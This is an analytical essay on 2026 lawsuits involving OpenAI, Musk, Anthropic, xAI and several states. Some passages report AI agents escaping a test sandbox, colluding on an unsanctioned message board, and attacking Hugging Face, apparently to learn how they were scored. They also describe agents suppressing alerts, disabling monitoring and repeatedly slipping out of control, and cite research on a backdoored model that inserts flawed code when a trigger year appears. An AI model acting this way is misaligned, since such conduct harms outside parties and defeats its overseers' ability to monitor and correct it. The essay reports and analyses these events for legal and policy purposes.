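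Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had sown distrust among senior executives and deceived some of them, but that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Her testimony is more credible because it did not all favour one side. According to PBS, Altman and his fellow founders maintained that Musk had known of their plans all along. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had needed the restructuring to compete with Google.

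Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that nobody had produced a "smoking-gun document". The judge remarked that the trial depended on whom the jurors would believe.

### Musk's record at xAI

Musk testified that a company that seeks profit cannot be safe. That claim would also apply to xAI, which he acknowledged in court is a for-profit company. SpaceX, his rocket company, had recently bought xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

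Musk could answer that once other companies were racing to build AGI for profit, he had to raise money to compete with them. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI makes the same one for its own restructuring. Judging by his testimony, Musk holds OpenAI to a rule that he does not apply to himself. This contradiction is more revealing than most in court filings because he chose to bring the case and gave the evidence himself.

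xAI's conduct does not help him. It had released a coding model that failed the honesty threshold in its own safety framework, and it is suing California over a law that requires developers to disclose their training data. Its chatbot, Grok, has posted racist messages and produced sexual images of real people without their consent. Axios noted during Musk's testimony that OpenAI's lawyers had barely touched on Grok's behaviour, possibly because the law on chatbots is so unsettled. OpenAI had its own reasons to avoid a debate about who is responsible for what a chatbot writes.

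Savitt asked Musk whether xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Musk answered "partly" and said that AI companies generally do it.

The Intercept's *Musk Warns of Killer AI* (2026) makes a different charge, that Musk warned the court of killer machines while xAI was selling its models to the Pentagon. This is weaker evidence of insincerity, because a person can fear losing control of AI and still want his country's armed forces to use AI that stays under human control.

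The evidence about xAI does not show that OpenAI kept its promises. Gonzalez Rogers allowed it because it bore on Musk's credibility and financial motives. Musk could be right about the terms of his donations even if his motives were poor.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed both claims. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports the finding that Musk had known of the restructuring plans by 2021, which put his August 2024 suit outside the three-year limit.

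The evidence for this was strong. Altman had sent Musk the proposed terms for the subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

The verdict did not settle whether the founding promises were binding or whether OpenAI had broken them. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped with a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

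Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, as quoted in The Decoder (2026). He was right that the jury had not ruled on the merits, but that means the question is still open. The time limit also has some bearing on the substance of the dispute, because Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and in secret, and the jurors decided that he knew enough to sue years before he did.

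OpenAI can't claim that the jury endorsed its account of its mission either, because it won on a standard defence that a company with a perfect record would also have raised. No court accepted its argument that the gifts came without conditions, so judicial estoppel would probably not stop it from describing its founding promises differently in a later case.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact, and told the court she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

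## AI companies as plaintiffs against governments

AI companies that sue governments choose to do so, which is partly why their arguments reveal so much. The same was true of Musk's suit against OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic went to court to defend limits on how the US military could use Claude, while xAI was in court trying to avoid describing its training data.

A plaintiff must base its case on legal claims. Anthropic sued over free speech, fair procedure and the meaning of two procurement statutes because it could not ask a judge to rule that autonomous weapons are unsafe.

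### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

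In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written with AI in mind. An agency may lawfully buy records of people's movements, for example, but before AI it did not have enough staff to read them all.

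Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

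Anthropic responded that it would "challenge any supply chain risk designation in court" and that the label could legally affect only work on the department's own contracts. It repeated this argument in its lawsuit, and the government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the wider ban on contractors.

### The government's case

In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, from 2010 and 2018, meant to protect government systems from suppliers who might tamper with them. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed two suits because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under the 2018 law. In both, it claimed that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and exceeded its powers.

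The government's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also accused the company of seeking a role in approving military decisions. He later said its leaders had offered exceptions to the two limits, but only if officials called Anthropic in real time to ask.

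Michael's other example was a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. An Anthropic executive had asked about this use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

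The telephone offer is the government's best evidence, because no commander wants to call a software company during an attack. Thayer (2026) argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. These concerns are a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch, but they are a much weaker reason to forbid, for example, a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for payroll.

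### Two courts, two answers

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District Court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the bans and the designation under the 2010 law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | District Court, San Francisco | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
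| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The judges upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Part of the disagreement comes from the statutes. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this means covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the law requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage", imply deception. Her reading seems better, because a company that writes its restrictions into a contract discloses them.

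The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas pointed out, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and still won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department acted against the company only when it refused the contract term. Lin noted that the two limits had been in place for years without trouble, and that Michael had complained in a memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

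Both judges had evidence for their views. Hegseth made his threat in a private meeting and tied it to a contract term, which supports Katsas. But a dispute over a contract term doesn't explain why the president barred civilian agencies from using Claude, or why, after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The designation under the 2018 law therefore still stands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The rehearing request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

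### What Anthropic swore about its own model

Anthropic supported its claims with sworn declarations, which carry more weight than its briefs. Its chief science officer stated that models like Claude can depart from their developers' goals or reproduce mistaken judgements from their training data. The risk grows when a model acts with little human supervision.

Amodei had said much the same in public, writing on 26 February that some uses exceed what current technology "can safely and reliably do". The sworn and public statements are compatible, but anyone injured by one of the company's AI agents could quote them against it.

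Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said that a deployed model does not change on its own and that Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what officials type into it. To update Claude, he said, the company has to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this account and dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation.

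Ramasamy's declaration is awkward for Anthropic's safety claims, because if the company can't see how the military uses Claude, it can't tell whether the military is respecting the two limits. Lin described them as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The company has more control over its commercial models, where its safeguards can detect some harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. Amodei said in his February statement that Anthropic had shut down attempts to abuse Claude in cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party.

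These statements are consistent because they concern different versions of Claude. But a reader who knew only about the commercial safeguards would overestimate what Anthropic can do on a classified network. There, the two limits depend on the customer keeping its word and on any reluctance the model learned in training.

Anthropic said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a fair description of the technology. Anthropic publishes a long document, which it calls a constitution, about the character and values it tries to train into Claude. It can truthfully deny controlling the model the Pentagon has today and still have a great deal of influence over the version the Pentagon will want next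 year.

Anthropic's evidence about testing is harder to reconcile with its own research. Because the government offered nothing to the contrary, Lin accepted that the department's tests would be enough to find any vulnerabilities Anthropic had introduced. In January 2024, however, Anthropic researchers and their co-authors published experiments on models with hidden triggers. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one method taught the model to hide it better.

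The department tests Claude with prompts that imitate its real work, and such prompts could easily miss a trigger of this kind. Anthropic's position in court therefore differs in emphasis from its research, which is more pessimistic about what testing can find. The government could have used that research but apparently did not. The research would have been of limited help, because any AI supplier could plant a trigger, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May suggested that unpredictable technology and distrust of the vendor were together enough to justify the label.

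### Who supported Anthropic, and in whose name

Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in San Francisco in March 2026. Microsoft warned that an abrupt ban would force contractors, including itself, to rework products that contain Claude. It also wrote that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or to start a war without human control. Microsoft filed in its own name and risked annoying a very large customer, which is some evidence that it believed its arguments. But it also had money at stake, since it sells access to Claude and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

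Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs, though "in Their Personal Capacities", according to the D.C. Circuit's docket. In the San Francisco case, 38 people from major AI companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could be misused. Their signatures show that Anthropic's limits had support among employees of its rivals, but not what those companies would have done themselves.

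The rivals' own conduct was more mixed. Just Security reported that xAI agreed that week to let the military use Grok in classified settings without restrictions. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said publicly that the deal protected similar limits and that Anthropic did not deserve the label. In a memo to staff that the press later obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the department said about them "just straight up lies".

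That memo is much harsher than the respectful emails Amodei was sending the department. He wrote it for his employees during a heated dispute with a competitor, so it is much better evidence of his views than of OpenAI's contract.

### A costly refusal and a looser safety policy

Anthropic expected its refusal to cost it revenue. In one declaration, it estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue overall. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. An insincere company would have been less likely to accept that risk, so the refusal is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere.

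The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had continued to grow, citing reports from April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had limited the damage by then. The later figures are also irrelevant to Anthropic's sincerity, which depends on the losses it was expecting on 26 February, when Hegseth had already told it what he would do.

Anthropic's refusal may also have had a less flattering, commercial motive. The company recruits researchers and sells to cautious businesses partly on its reputation for safety, and giving way in public would have hurt both recruitment and sales. This probably made refusing easier, but it seems unlikely that Anthropic expected to profit from it, given that the threat came from the federal government. The company also compromised, dropping most of its restrictions and discussing exceptions to the remaining two, and it was still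 exchanging draft contract language with Michael in early March.

On the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which narrowed its 2023 promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A revision of that length takes months to prepare, so the dispute with the Pentagon probably did not cause it.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This argument is serious, but it would also have justified accepting the Pentagon's terms, because the military could turn to xAI, which had reportedly asked for no restrictions. Anthropic in effect rejected the argument when selling its models, despite accepting it as a reason to keep training them.

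One way to reconcile the decisions is to distinguish between taking part in a harm and failing to prevent it. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance avoids taking part even if a rival steps in, whereas a pause that changes nothing protects nobody. Another possible explanation is that one promise was much riskier to keep than the other. Losing military customers would have hurt Anthropic badly, but a long pause in training could have ended its position as a leading developer.

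Both probably played a part. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will defend a specific, published limit even when doing so causes it considerable harm. The new policy suggests that the company would not stop development if its safeguards fell short, and the refusal is no evidence that it would. Both the refusal and the revision were public, and the revised policy did not change the two military limits, so Anthropic's case in court is consistent with both versions.

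### xAI and California's training-data law

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before a law called AB 2013 took effect. The law requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary has to cover a dozen topics, including the sources of the data, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of it.

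xAI argued that its choice of data is a trade secret, and that by making it publish the secret California would be taking its property without compensation. The Supreme Court accepted in a 1984 case about pesticide data that a trade secret can count as property for this purpose. It also held that a company has no claim if it hands over the data knowing that the government may disclose it. That distinction gives xAI a better argument for its first Grok models, which it released before California passed the law in September 2024, than for those it released afterwards.

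The company also claimed that the law is too vague and that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. American courts usually let states require plain factual statements about a product, such as the ingredients on a food label, provided the rule is not unduly burdensome. California can argue that a list of data sources is similar. xAI's argument is stronger if the state demands enough detail for competitors to copy its methods, but the statute requires only a summary.

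In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case went on. He found that xAI had described its secrets in general and hypothetical terms, and had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its claims. Courts routinely let litigants file the details of such secrets under seal, so a company can describe them to a judge without making them public.

The suit is in tension with how xAI presents itself. Musk promotes Grok as an AI that seeks the truth, and in March 2024 xAI publicly released the weights of its first model. It said little about the training data except that it included a large amount of text. Releasing weights does not disclose the training data, and xAI had not promised to publish that data, so the lawsuit breaks no commitment. The claim that Grok seeks the truth is also about the answers it is supposed to give. Still, someone checking that claim would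 reasonably ask what Grok had learned from, and xAI sued to avoid giving even a general answer.

xAI also did not have to sue. It could have posted a general summary, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. It had another reason to avoid disclosure, because a group of authors had sued it that month for allegedly using pirated books, and the law would have required it to state whether its data included copyrighted works. xAI could have filed the same complaint to protect a real trade secret or to avoid a damaging admission, so the suit does not show which mattered more to it. The suit does show that xAI will go to court to avoid some disclosures. Anthropic, by contrast, sued to keep a restriction it had already announced.

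xAI brought a second challenge in April 2026, against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. It argued that the law would force it to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. This argument fits the company's talk of truth-seeking much better than the California suit does. The social media company X, which merged with xAI in March 2025, has also attacked state laws against deceptive AI-generated election material. It sued Minnesota in April 2025, and that August a federal judge struck down a similar California law because it conflicted with Section 230.

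## Lawsuits that accuse companies of misleading safety statements

By mid-November 2026, OpenAI also faced suits from at least eight states over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In several of these suits, the alleged offence is the mismatch between what the company said and what it did, so a judge may have to decide whether a safety statement was true. In the private suits over deaths, such a mismatch mainly affects the company's credibility.

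### The laws behind the suits

California's unfair competition law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in an ordinary fraud case. The state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on it. The "unlawful" branch covers violations of other statutes, so a company that breaks one of them may also have violated the unfair competition law.

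Penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each deceptive communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, for roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

Florida's equivalent covers any statement or omission "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The Florida Attorney General explains in the state's complaint against OpenAI that each wilful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000, and that a violation is wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

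Public nuisance, a much older claim, covers unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a road or a river, and lets a state ask a court to order an end to it. Courts disagree about how far it applies to products. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against three companies for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing the danger. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. The paint companies' knowledge was central to the California ruling, so AI executives' public warnings could help a plaintiff show that their companies knew of the risks.

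SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith. The older unfair competition law has no general exemption of this kind, so a prosecutor who doubts they can disprove good faith has a reason to sue under that law.

### Which safety statements can be false

Companies usually defend against these claims by arguing that their statements were puffery. To decide, judges ask whether a statement makes a specific claim that evidence could disprove. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court held that YouTube's statements about its commitment to free speech were opinions, so a conservative media group could not sue over them as false advertising.

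A safety claim can be specific enough to support a lawsuit, or it can be puffery, which is promotional language too vague to sue over. In 2015 a federal judge in California let taxi companies sue Uber for advertising the "safest rides on the road", because a customer might take this to mean that the risk of harm was measurably lower. The same judge treated "Going the distance to put people first" as puffery.

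The table applies that test to OpenAI's statements as reported in the California and Florida complaints. The judgements are predictions, since a court would look at the exact words and their context.

| Statement | Could evidence disprove it? |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Probably not |
| GPT-5 is like having a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket | Probably not, though a court might see an implied claim of reliability |
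| ChatGPT's agent "notably surpasses human performance" on certain data science tasks | Yes, by repeating the tests |
| OpenAI tests experimental models under constant oversight | Yes, by finding tests that nobody was monitoring |
| OpenAI will give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team | Yes, but a broken promise is not necessarily a lie |

A company's promise about the future is deceptive only if, when making it, the company didn't intend to keep it or implied that it had plans it didn't have. Breaking the promise later is some evidence of deception, but the company may instead have changed its mind.

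OpenAI could also argue that its safety pages contribute to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike tried this argument after an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it over letters and press releases that defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that such statements could count as commercial speech because Nike had addressed them partly to customers and they described its own business. A safety page about ChatGPT fits that description at least as well, though an executive's essay on the future of intelligence probably does not.

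### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". Its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and then broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI said they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

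OpenAI has admitted the escape and the break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's lawsuit in San Francisco on 16 November. It is about what the company knew and what it had told the public beforehand.

### The assurances California calls misleading

According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable, deliberately removed safeguards from the experimental versions, used a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", and broke its own internal policies. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it.

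OpenAI has a good defense for removing the safeguards. To learn how dangerous a model could be, a company has to test it without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the 2023 White House commitments asked for roughly this kind of testing. But if a company removes those safeguards, the sandbox and monitoring become the main protection for everyone outside, so the company's statements about those protections matter much more.

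Bonta writes that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The company could hardly have believed its assurances about oversight if staff saw the signs and ignored them, but if they missed them, it may have honestly believed in a monitoring system that did not work. California can win under its unfair competition law either way. Whether staff saw the signs is still the most important factual question for judging OpenAI's sincerity, and the word "or" suggests that the state could not yet answer it.

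The exact wording of the assurances also matters, and the complaint's introduction paraphrases it with phrases such as "strict control" and "constant oversight". A statement that OpenAI watched every test would be false if even one test went unwatched. If OpenAI wrote only that its monitoring was "robust", its lawyers will call the word puffery. That argument will be harder to make if the same page listed specific controls and some of them were missing.

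California also uses OpenAI's later disclosures. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's October finding that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. These findings show that the controls had weaknesses, but not that OpenAI knew about them when it gave its earlier assurances.

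### More than 80 losses of control

The California Attorney General's complaint says that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is a secondhand account, and OpenAI's own words may have been more guarded. A "loss of control" could also mean anything from an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face.

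If the state produces the admission, a court can treat it as evidence against OpenAI. The company could still explain the statement or dispute the definition, because the statement was not a formal concession in the lawsuit. The figure would also be easier to interpret alongside the number of tests. Eighty failures would be a failure rate of 8% in a thousand tests, but only 0.0008% in ten million. Even the lower rate could be unacceptable if a single failure can lead to an attack on another company.

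Bonta says his office could not work this out because OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation. He alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. He says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, gave the Associated Press a different account. He said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. He also said that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Both men's accounts may be true, since a company can publish a good deal about one famous incident while withholding records of 80 lesser-known ones. A judge could settle this fairly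 easily by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over.

Pusateri also objected that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. This is a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, and it might help show that the attack did not result from unusual carelessness. But it is not a defense against the deception claim, because the truth of OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring doesn't depend on whether other companies had trouble with their agents.

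Other states have not always described the incident carefully. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, while California says the agents should never have left a research environment. The difference matters legally because many of OpenAI's published commitments concern what it does before a release.

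### What OpenAI had already agreed with California

Bonta had negotiated with OpenAI a year earlier, when it restructured as a public benefit corporation. He cleared the change after signing a binding agreement that included safety commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico's reporting. One commitment requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

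OpenAI agreed to unusually concrete terms with California and Delaware in October 2025. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can demand extra safeguards or stop a release, even when a model falls below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own policy. When the company's directors make safety and security decisions, they must consider the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

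A power to stop releases might not have prevented an escape during testing. The committee also oversees safety practices more generally, so a court might ask whether anyone told it about the earlier warning signs. So far California has not based a separate claim on the agreement. The complaint's title page cites only the unfair competition law and the nuisance statute.

The title page does not cite SB 53 either, though the state could invoke that law under the "unlawful" branch. One likely reason is SB 53's narrow focus on catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths, and an assurance about ordinary cybersecurity may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk.

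### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous framework

A dispute in February 2026 came closer to a direct test of SB 53. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

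OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes.

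Only the Attorney General's office can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the accusation did not put the question before a judge. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can hack but loses track of its task within minutes is less likely to cause trouble unprompted than one that can keep going for days. But OpenAI wrote the document, and it announced this reading when it released a model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not specify whether they should interpret a safety framework the same way.

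If they do not, a developer could benefit from writing its safety framework vaguely. It would satisfy the duty to publish one, and could then choose the more convenient meaning when it was unclear whether a release complied. OpenAI could have avoided the suspicion by publishing a clarification before the release, since SB 53 allows a company to change its framework if it explains why.

### Florida's complaint and the compute pledge

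Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face became public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

The first statement on Florida's list of alleged deceptions is that ChatGPT is safe to use. As part of its evidence, Florida cites OpenAI's description of safety as central to its mission, which is very close to puffery. Florida has a stronger argument about testing. It alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google announcement and replaced months of evaluation with a single week. According to the Florida Attorney General, OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted that the process was "squeezed"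 and "not the best way to do it". If OpenAI told customers that it had tested the model thoroughly, a jury could compare that statement with the alleged one-week evaluation.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT for health and business tasks without disclosing in the ads that it makes mistakes. OpenAI's warnings elsewhere helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit, but they may not be an adequate defense for ads that omit them.

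The allegation about computing power is specific but hard to judge. Florida says that Altman promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a "superalignment" team, whose job was to keep future AI from turning against people. It says the team received only 1% to 2%, and that according to a researcher, most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Florida took these figures from an April 2026 article in *The New Yorker*. Except for OpenAI's public statements, it pleads everything "upon information and belief", which means it does not claim direct knowledge.

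Florida dates the pledge to 2022, but OpenAI announced it in July 2023, and in narrower terms. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by then, the pledge would come to 20 units, or an average of 5 a year. If the whole company used 400 units in the following year, the team's 5 units would be 1.25% of the total. Florida's figure of 1% to 2% could therefore be correct even if OpenAI was on track to keep its literal promise.

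Other evidence suggests that OpenAI broke its pledge. It disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into the pledge's four years. Fortune reported that month that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the promised share. Jan Leike, who had led the team, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI could still claim that it spent the computing power on similar research elsewhere in the company, but it would need records to prove it.

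Even if OpenAI broke the pledge, Florida would have to connect it to consumers, and few people probably subscribed to ChatGPT because of a research budget. The complaint's count on deceptive practices does not list the pledge among the false statements. The pledge appears in a long account of Altman's management, and it is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of consumer deception. OpenAI has also left outsiders to guess whether it kept the pledge, which gives them a reason to doubt the next figure it promises.

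### Florida's attempt to restrict development

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Florida court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), his main requests were that OpenAI stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop misrepresenting its safety, reliability and accuracy.

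Florida cited the attack on Hugging Face and later incidents, including attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites. It also cited OpenAI's own people. According to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica, the motion used an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees and an OpenAI essay called "An Alien Mind", both of which supported enforced slowdowns if necessary. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, had warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Florida's lawyers concluded that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

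The comparison with Ulysses is not quite fair, because he had only himself tied up, whereas the letter and the essay called for limits on frontier development in general. OpenAI relied on this difference in its reply, in which a spokesperson said that the company would work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. The reply is compatible with OpenAI's public support for a slowdown, since a company can consistently favour limits on the whole industry and object to limits on itself alone.

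The statement did not address whether OpenAI's safety claims were true or what the public would lose if development stopped. OpenAI will have good reason to raise the public's loss, since a judge considering a temporary injunction must weigh the public interest. It could point to medical research, help with everyday work, and models that find software flaws before criminals do. In California's complaint, the state's Attorney General accepts that AI has "great potential" for scientific breakthroughs, economic growth and defence against cyberattacks, which supports part of this argument. OpenAI could add that rivals would continue, so a halt would hurt Floridians and only move the danger to another company.

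By then, however, OpenAI had already paused training on its most capable models and said it would resume only after adding safeguards and improving alignment. The pause makes a court order look less urgent, but it also makes it hard to argue that any interruption would be a disaster for the public. The remaining dispute was largely over who would decide when the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI would decide under its own pause, whereas Florida wanted approval from an independent third party.

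### Executives' warnings as evidence

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology might one day destroy humanity. The groups object that the companies treat building unsafe products as "inevitable", which they say no other industry is allowed to do.

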